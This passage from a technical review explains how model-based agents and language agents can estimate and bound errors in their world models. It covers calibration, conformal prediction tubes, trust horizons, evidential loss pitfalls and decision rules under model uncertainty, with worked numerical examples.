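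ITP accounts for the world model's errors only indirectly. A misleading imagined future makes the expert's action look less likely, so the agent learns to imagine fewer steps in situations where that tends to happen. But it chooses the number of steps from the current situation, before the simulation starts. If an invented object appears in the second step, the rule can't prevent the third step from building on it.

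### Can a language agent tell when its simulation is wrong?

Few studies test this directly. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current world models for language agents mostly predict the results of actions and leave the agent to keep track of what it doesn't know. Work on confidence often measures something other than whether these predictions are correct. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), for example, estimates from a model's internal activity whether it will complete a programming task, but an agent can succeed after a false prediction or fail after a correct one.

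Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested how agents use a simulator, with nine models that accept both images and text, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 4. For interactive tasks such as pushing boxes to their targets, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Some agents still consulted it in fewer than 1% of cases, agents misused about 15% of the predictions, and having the simulator lowered performance by up to 5%. On the interactive tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with it. Distrusting an exact simulator would have been a mistake on these tasks, so the result shows that agents used good predictions poorly. It leaves open whether they could have spotted bad ones. Newer models may behave differently.

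*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested an agent with a flawed simulator in the board game Diplomacy. All players reveal their moves at the same time, so the result of a move depends on what the others do. The agent sampled several candidate moves, had a language model predict the board after each, and chose the best. When the language model didn't know the other players' moves, the agent gained almost nothing, but the predicted gain kept rising as it considered more candidates. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and the agent had no sign of it from the simulation.

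*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It compares rules for when an agent should act on its world model's advice, using three benchmarks that score whether the agent calls the right software tools with the right inputs. The table gives success rates for agents built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| When the agent follows the world model | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
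|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% |
| Always | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| When a confidence test passes | 35.1% | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| When a consistency test passes | 46.4% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| When a pessimistic test passes | 41.6% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Dual-Frontier's rule | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

On two of the benchmarks, even simple tests separated good advice from bad well enough to help a great deal. On BFCL v4, following the world model every time lowered the agent's score by 47 points. Each of the three simple tests recovered only part of that loss, so the agent still did worse than it would have with no world model. The pattern was the same with a second language model, Qwen3-8B. A warning signal that works on one set of tasks can lead an agent to trust its world model far too much on another.

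Dual-Frontier compares a plan's predicted advantage with the error that could affect that particular choice. Suppose the world model predicts that a new plan beats the agent's usual one by 3 points. If the model's errors could distort the comparison by at most 2 points, and the estimate of the advantage could be off by another 0.5, the new plan is still better by at least 0.5 and the agent adopts it. If the distortion could be 4 points, the agent keeps its usual plan and gathers evidence about the model. This means the agent can tolerate a large error that is irrelevant to the choice, though even a tiny relevant error can matter when two plans are almost tied.

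Zhu and colleagues also prove that an agent can't always identify the cause of its failures by observing them. A bad result may come from a sound decision rule acting on a wrong prediction from the world model, or from a poor rule misusing a good prediction. In their example, the two cases produce identical records however long the agent runs, because the difference lies in actions it never tries, so the agent has to test some predictions on purpose. Part of Dual-Frontier's advantage in the table may come from this extra checking. Tool calls also involve much shorter futures than a robot's rollout. *DreamLedger* (2026) applies a related idea on a real robot arm, using a record of how earlier predictions turned out to determine whether the robot may rely on the next one.

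## Can an agent's doubt be calibrated or guaranteed?

An agent can correct its stated uncertainty to match the errors in recorded data, and conformal prediction can turn those errors into a bound with a proven failure rate. Both work only if future rollouts resemble the recorded ones, but a planner that acts on its model's predictions changes which states the agent reaches. Guarantees that still hold after such a change either need further assumptions about the environment or hold only on average over the long run.

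### When 80% means 80%

A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. For a quantity such as the hopper's forward speed, a calibrated model's 90% intervals contain the real speed in nine cases out of ten. To be useful, predictions also have to be *sharp*, with narrow intervals and probabilities close to 0 or 1. If half of all backward leans end in a fall, a model that predicts a 50% chance of falling for every lean is calibrated, but it can't help the agent tell a safe lean from a dangerous one.

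Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a recalibration step to model-based learning. The agent holds back some recorded transitions and checks where each real outcome fell in the model's predicted distribution. If only 60% of outcomes fall below the model's predicted 80th percentile, the agent relabels that level as the 60th percentile. The agent then fits a small function to many such comparisons and uses it to correct every later prediction, leaving the dynamics model unchanged.

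One test used a planner that orders perishable goods for a supermarket, based on sales records for 100 products. Recalibration cut combined waste and unmet demand from 20,506 units to 16,793. The original planner had ordered too little, so it wasted only 1.0% of its stock but had shortages equal to 5.4%. With recalibration, waste rose to 2.2% and shortages fell to 2.8%. On HalfCheetah, a recalibrated ensemble needed half as much data as the previous leading method.

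Better calibration doesn't always bring more reward. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) pairs a model that makes single predictions with a second network that looks up the errors made at similar points in earlier rollouts. On five simulated systems, its average calibration error was 0.046, compared with 0.075 for the best ensemble method. But when it replaced the ensemble in the PETS planner, the score on HalfCheetah rose only from 7,100 to 7,170, and scores on two of the other three tasks fell slightly. A possible reason, suggested earlier by Malik and colleagues, is that a planner can choose well with badly calibrated predictions if they still rank its actions correctly.

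Long rollouts are harder to recalibrate. Singh tried a separate correction for each horizon on the ANYmal D model, whose predicted spread was 6.6 times too small after one step and 31 times too small after 100. Corrections fitted on nine recordings brought the share of outcomes within one standard deviation close to the ideal 68% on the tenth. But at 100 steps, only 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, instead of the ideal 95%, because very large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts, and those are the errors most likely to matter to a robot that can fall.

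### Calibrated on which states?

Suppose 95% of the hopper's recorded steps are ordinary hops and 5% are leans. The model's 90% intervals contain the real outcome for 92% of the hops but only 52% of the leans. Overall, they contain it for 90% of the steps, so the model passes the calibration test. If a planner then finds a plan that spends half its steps leaning, the same model's intervals will contain the real outcome only 72% of the time, because more of the steps are in states where the intervals are too narrow. The real figure could be lower still, since the planner's search also favors leans that the model overrates.

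Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy. But they define calibration over one distribution of states and actions, so the result holds only if the model is calibrated on the states that this policy visits. An agent still searching for a policy has no data from many of those states.

Theories of exploration often assume much more. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) requires the true dynamics to lie within a known multiple of the model's predicted standard deviation at every state and action at once. The paper notes that this assumption is common, and that a model's uncertainty doesn't provably guide exploration without it. The assumption holds for certain classes of smooth functions. Recalibrating a neural network's one-step predictions corrects them only on average over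 the data, and doesn't establish a bound at every state.

### A bound from 99 rollouts

*Split conformal prediction* needs no assumption about the model's quality. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard version, which would work for the hopper as follows:

1. Record 99 real runs that the model didn't train on, and have the model predict each path.
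2. For each run, find the largest distance between the predicted and real states at any step.
3. Sort the 99 distances and take the 90th smallest, say 4 cm.
4. For the next run, draw a tube with a radius of 4 cm around the predicted path.

The real path will stay inside the tube with a probability of at least 90%. If the new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With N runs and an allowed error rate α, the agent takes the error in place

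$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument holds even if every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake, because the agent measures errors against real outcomes. A bad model simply gets a wide tube.

Stronger guarantees need more data. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 runs, and with only 99 the agent has to use the largest error. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 runs. The 90% figure is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. With one set of 99 runs, the true rate will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

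The figure is also an average over situations. If one run in ten starts with a stumble, the bound can fail after every stumble, hold in every other run, and still meet that figure. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) makes the bound depend on what the robot sees, so it can be wider on unfamiliar ground. In simulated navigation tests, the robot slowed down in uncertain regions and reached all its goals without a collision. Calibration data from other environments worked about as well as data from the test environment.

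*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), an early use of the method in MPC, notes that bounding each step separately and adding up the risks can make a planner too cautious. To cover all of a 20-step plan with 90% probability this way, the agent needs a 99.5% bound at each step, which takes at least 199 runs. Using the largest error in each run avoids the need for extra data, but gives the first step as wide a margin as the last.

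### When the plan changes the errors

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Runs recorded under one fixed policy, each from an independent start, meet this condition. The condition fails when the agent uses the model and its 4 cm bound to choose a faster gait, because the next run comes from a policy that produced none of the calibration data. Recording new runs under the faster gait gives a new bound, which may lead the planner to choose yet another gait.

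Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. Their model of the pedestrian did not include this reaction. A tube around the predicted path, calibrated once with a radius of about 0.54, should have contained 90% of the pedestrian's paths but contained almost none after the car changed its plan. Recalibrating after every change worked only once the plan had settled.

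Their solution adds a margin for the change of plan:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta\,\|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}\|$$

Here q is the bound measured under the old plan, the last factor is the largest change in any control input, and β limits how far such a change can move the pedestrian. If q is 0.5, β is 1.5 and the largest change is 0.2, the new radius is 0.8. In the simulation, the radius started large and settled at about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the 90% target.

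The method needs a safe starting radius and a valid β, and the car test used 1,000 simulated runs per round. β would be hard to use for a hopper, because a tiny change in torque can decide whether the foot touches the ground. The extra margin isn't always necessary. In a second test, with simulated quadcopters, all the methods stayed safe because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the change.

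A planner's caution can change the data it is calibrated on, because surrounding agents respond when it leaves them more room. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) addresses this by recalibrating repeatedly until the bound and the behavior settle. In simulations with two or three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the change in behavior, using data from a safe policy to set how far an untested policy may depart from it, given the risk that the user accepts.

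### Adjusting the bound while the robot runs

An online agent can also correct its bound from experience. In a simple form of *adaptive conformal prediction*, the agent updates the bound q after each prediction:

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(\text{miss} - 0.1)$$

"Miss" is 1 if the real state fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise. With η = 10 cm, a miss widens the bound by 9 cm and a hit narrows it by 1 cm. These changes cancel out when one prediction in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the floor or the policy keeps changing.

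*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such regions to block actions that might lead to a collision with a moving agent. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends the idea to predictions several steps ahead, with a dynamics model that changes as the robot moves. Its safety guarantee also holds over the long run.

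A guarantee that holds only as a long-run average is weak protection for a robot that can break. The misses may cluster just after the floor turns slippery, when the bound is still narrow, and later accurate predictions won't undo a fall. An offline agent can't use the method during training because it never observes the outcomes of its new policy.

### Certifying a number of steps

Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, applies conformal prediction directly to the question of how many steps an agent can trust. The method measures a latent model's typical one-step error δ and the rate λ at which small errors grow, then estimates the error after H steps as

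$$\delta\,(1 + e^{\lambda} + e^{2\lambda} + \dots + e^{(H-1)\lambda})$$

This estimate has the same form as the earlier Lipschitz bound, with e<sup>λ</sup> in place of K, but it uses measured rates instead of worst cases. The trust horizon is the largest H at which the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. If δ is 1 and the tolerance is 10, the horizon is ten steps when errors don't grow and five when λ is 0.2, a rate close to those Wang measured.

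A conformal step then multiplies the whole error curve by a factor large enough that the certified horizon does not exceed the true one in at least 90% of new tests. In Wang's main tests, the factor was 1.0, so the raw estimate needed no correction. None of 50 tests certified too many steps, which puts the true failure rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The certified horizon was typically two thirds of the measured one. But all horizons were between one and eight steps, so the tests don't show how well the method works for rollouts of hundreds of steps.

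The "orbit" in the title is the set of all rotated versions of a situation. If the environment and the model both behave the same way in rotated situations, errors are the same in every direction, so calibration in one direction covers them all. In a 3D task with objects on a table, three models built with this symmetry passed after calibration in a single direction. An ordinary model certified too many steps in 40% of cases after calibration in one direction, and in 11% after calibration in four. Another was safe but overly cautious, and a third failed in training. The environment must actually have the symmetry, and on a table, gravity leaves only rotations around the vertical axis.

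The certificate also didn't clearly help with planning. The first trained model planned best at about the certified horizon, but across ten models Wang found no detectable link between certified horizon and planning, though the test was too small to rule one out. Three of the ten failed at every horizon. The predictor also barely used the agent's actions, since setting them to zero left its one-step error unchanged. Such a model can predict recorded motion well enough to be certified and still be a poor guide to which action to take.

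### Why prediction loss doesn't teach a network its own ignorance

A network could instead learn to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty. Some methods train it to output a distribution over probabilities, which should be wide when data is scarce and narrow when it is plentiful. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the usual losses don't reward the network for matching the distribution's width to the amount of data.

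Suppose a coin has landed heads in six of ten tosses. A network might reasonably split its belief equally between a 40% and an 80% chance of heads. Its squared error, averaged over those two possibilities, is 0.20 if the next toss is heads and 0.40 if it is tails. For a network that is certain the chance is 60%, the error is 0.16 or 0.36. That is 0.04 lower either way, so training removes the doubt, whether the network has seen ten tosses or ten thousand. Singh found the same flaw in the ANYmal D model's loss, which drove the predicted variance to zero.

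The common remedy is to add a term to the loss that pulls the network towards complete ignorance. Bengs and colleagues simulated this for a fair coin. The table gives the uncertainty that minimizes the loss, on a scale from 0 (certain) to about 10 (complete ignorance).

| Strength of the extra term | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
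| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With the extra term, doubt shrinks as data accumulates, but the amount of doubt depends on a number the user picks. Bengs and colleagues prove that the network is always certain if the term is weak enough and never becomes certain if it is strong enough. Their proofs do not cover a range in between. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) later generalized the result and concluded that no loss seems to reward honest epistemic uncertainty the way ordinary losses reward honest probabilities. In LucidWM, Wen and colleagues use a term of this kind to pull evidence towards zero.

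One reply is that the theorems cover only networks trained to output a measure of their own doubt. The proof doesn't apply to ensembles, because each member learns only an ordinary prediction, but nothing in the loss makes the spread of those predictions the right size either. A Bayesian would reply that doubt always needs a *prior*, a statement of what the agent believed before seeing data. Bengs and colleagues largely agree, but they object that a loss with an adjustable extra term hides the choice of prior.

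*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) proposes a target for epistemic uncertainty that needs no prior, roughly the range of predictions a training method would give across different samples of data. The evidential methods it examined didn't match that target. Ensembles trained on resampled data are closer to it in design, but a network too simple to model foot contact would make similar mistakes on every sample.

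For many agents, the most practical approach is to predict the model's errors instead of its ignorance. A network can learn to do this from the model's actual errors on held-out recordings, as HopCast does.

### Three rules for one choice

Even well-calibrated doubt doesn't determine what the agent should do. A principled rule would derive the acceptable amount of doubt from what the agent stands to gain or lose.

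Suppose a hopper can use a steady gait that earns 5 points per attempt, or try a lean that nobody has recorded. Five models fit the data equally well. Two predict that the lean earns 9 points and three predict a fall, which earns 0. The agent could use any of three rules:

- The worst-case rule picks the plan with the best result under its least favorable model.
- The expected-value rule averages over the models and counts what the agent would learn along the way.
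- The threshold rule rejects any plan on which the models' predictions have a standard deviation above 2 points, then picks the best average.

| Situation | Worst case | Expected value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Steady gait | Steady gait | Steady gait |
| Ten attempts, falls do no damage | Steady gait | Try the lean | Steady gait |
| Ten attempts, a fall breaks the leg | Steady gait | Steady gait | Steady gait |
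| Two models predict 14 points for the lean and three predict 9 | Lean | Lean | Steady gait |

For a single attempt, the lean averages 3.6 points, less than the steady gait's 5. If the agent has ten attempts and falls do no damage, it can try the lean once and then keep whichever gait is better. That earns 90 points if the lean works and 45 if it doesn't, or 63 on average, compared with 50 for the steady gait. If a fall breaks the leg, the average drops to 36, so an agent that maximizes expected value avoids the lean without any separate penalty.

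The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, and its promised return holds if the true model is on the list. But one far-fetched model can rule out a good action, so the choice depends heavily on who draws up the list. The expected-value rule can justify a useful experiment, and Ni and colleagues prove that it beats worst-case planning by a definite margin on some datasets that leave out good actions. Its weakness is that it needs accurate probabilities. In the harmless case, trying the lean is worthwhile whenever its chance of working is above one in nine. Five equally weighted networks can't represent a chance between zero and one in five, so they can't show whether the chance is above one in nine.

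A threshold is quick to compute and easy to inspect, and conformal prediction can tie it to a known failure rate. But it doesn't account for the stakes, so in the last row it rejects the lean even though every model predicts a better result from the lean than from the steady gait. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) avoids a single cutoff by estimating the model's error at each state and steering an MPC planner towards states with lower error, while still allowing paths outside the training data.

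### When the true model isn't on the list

All three rules can fail together. If all five models wrongly predict 9 points for a gait that ends in a fall, every rule chooses that gait.

Learning doesn't always fix this. Suppose the lean works half the time, but the agent considers only models in which it works 10% or 30% of the time. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, the 30% model is more than 10<sup>18</sup> times as likely as the 10% model, so the agent has almost no doubt left, even though both models are wrong. The agent could detect the error by checking the 30% model against the data, because a 30% chance would produce 50 or more successes less than once in 10,000 such series. It therefore has to test whether its best model fits the data at all, as well as which model fits best.

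Recalibration can limit the damage from an overly simple model. Malik and colleagues tested it on an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options and assumes that rewards follow a linear formula. Recalibration made no difference on artificial data where the assumption was true. On a set of census records where it was presumably false, recalibration raised the agent's total reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. The model was still too simple, and the agent still missed about half of the possible reward.
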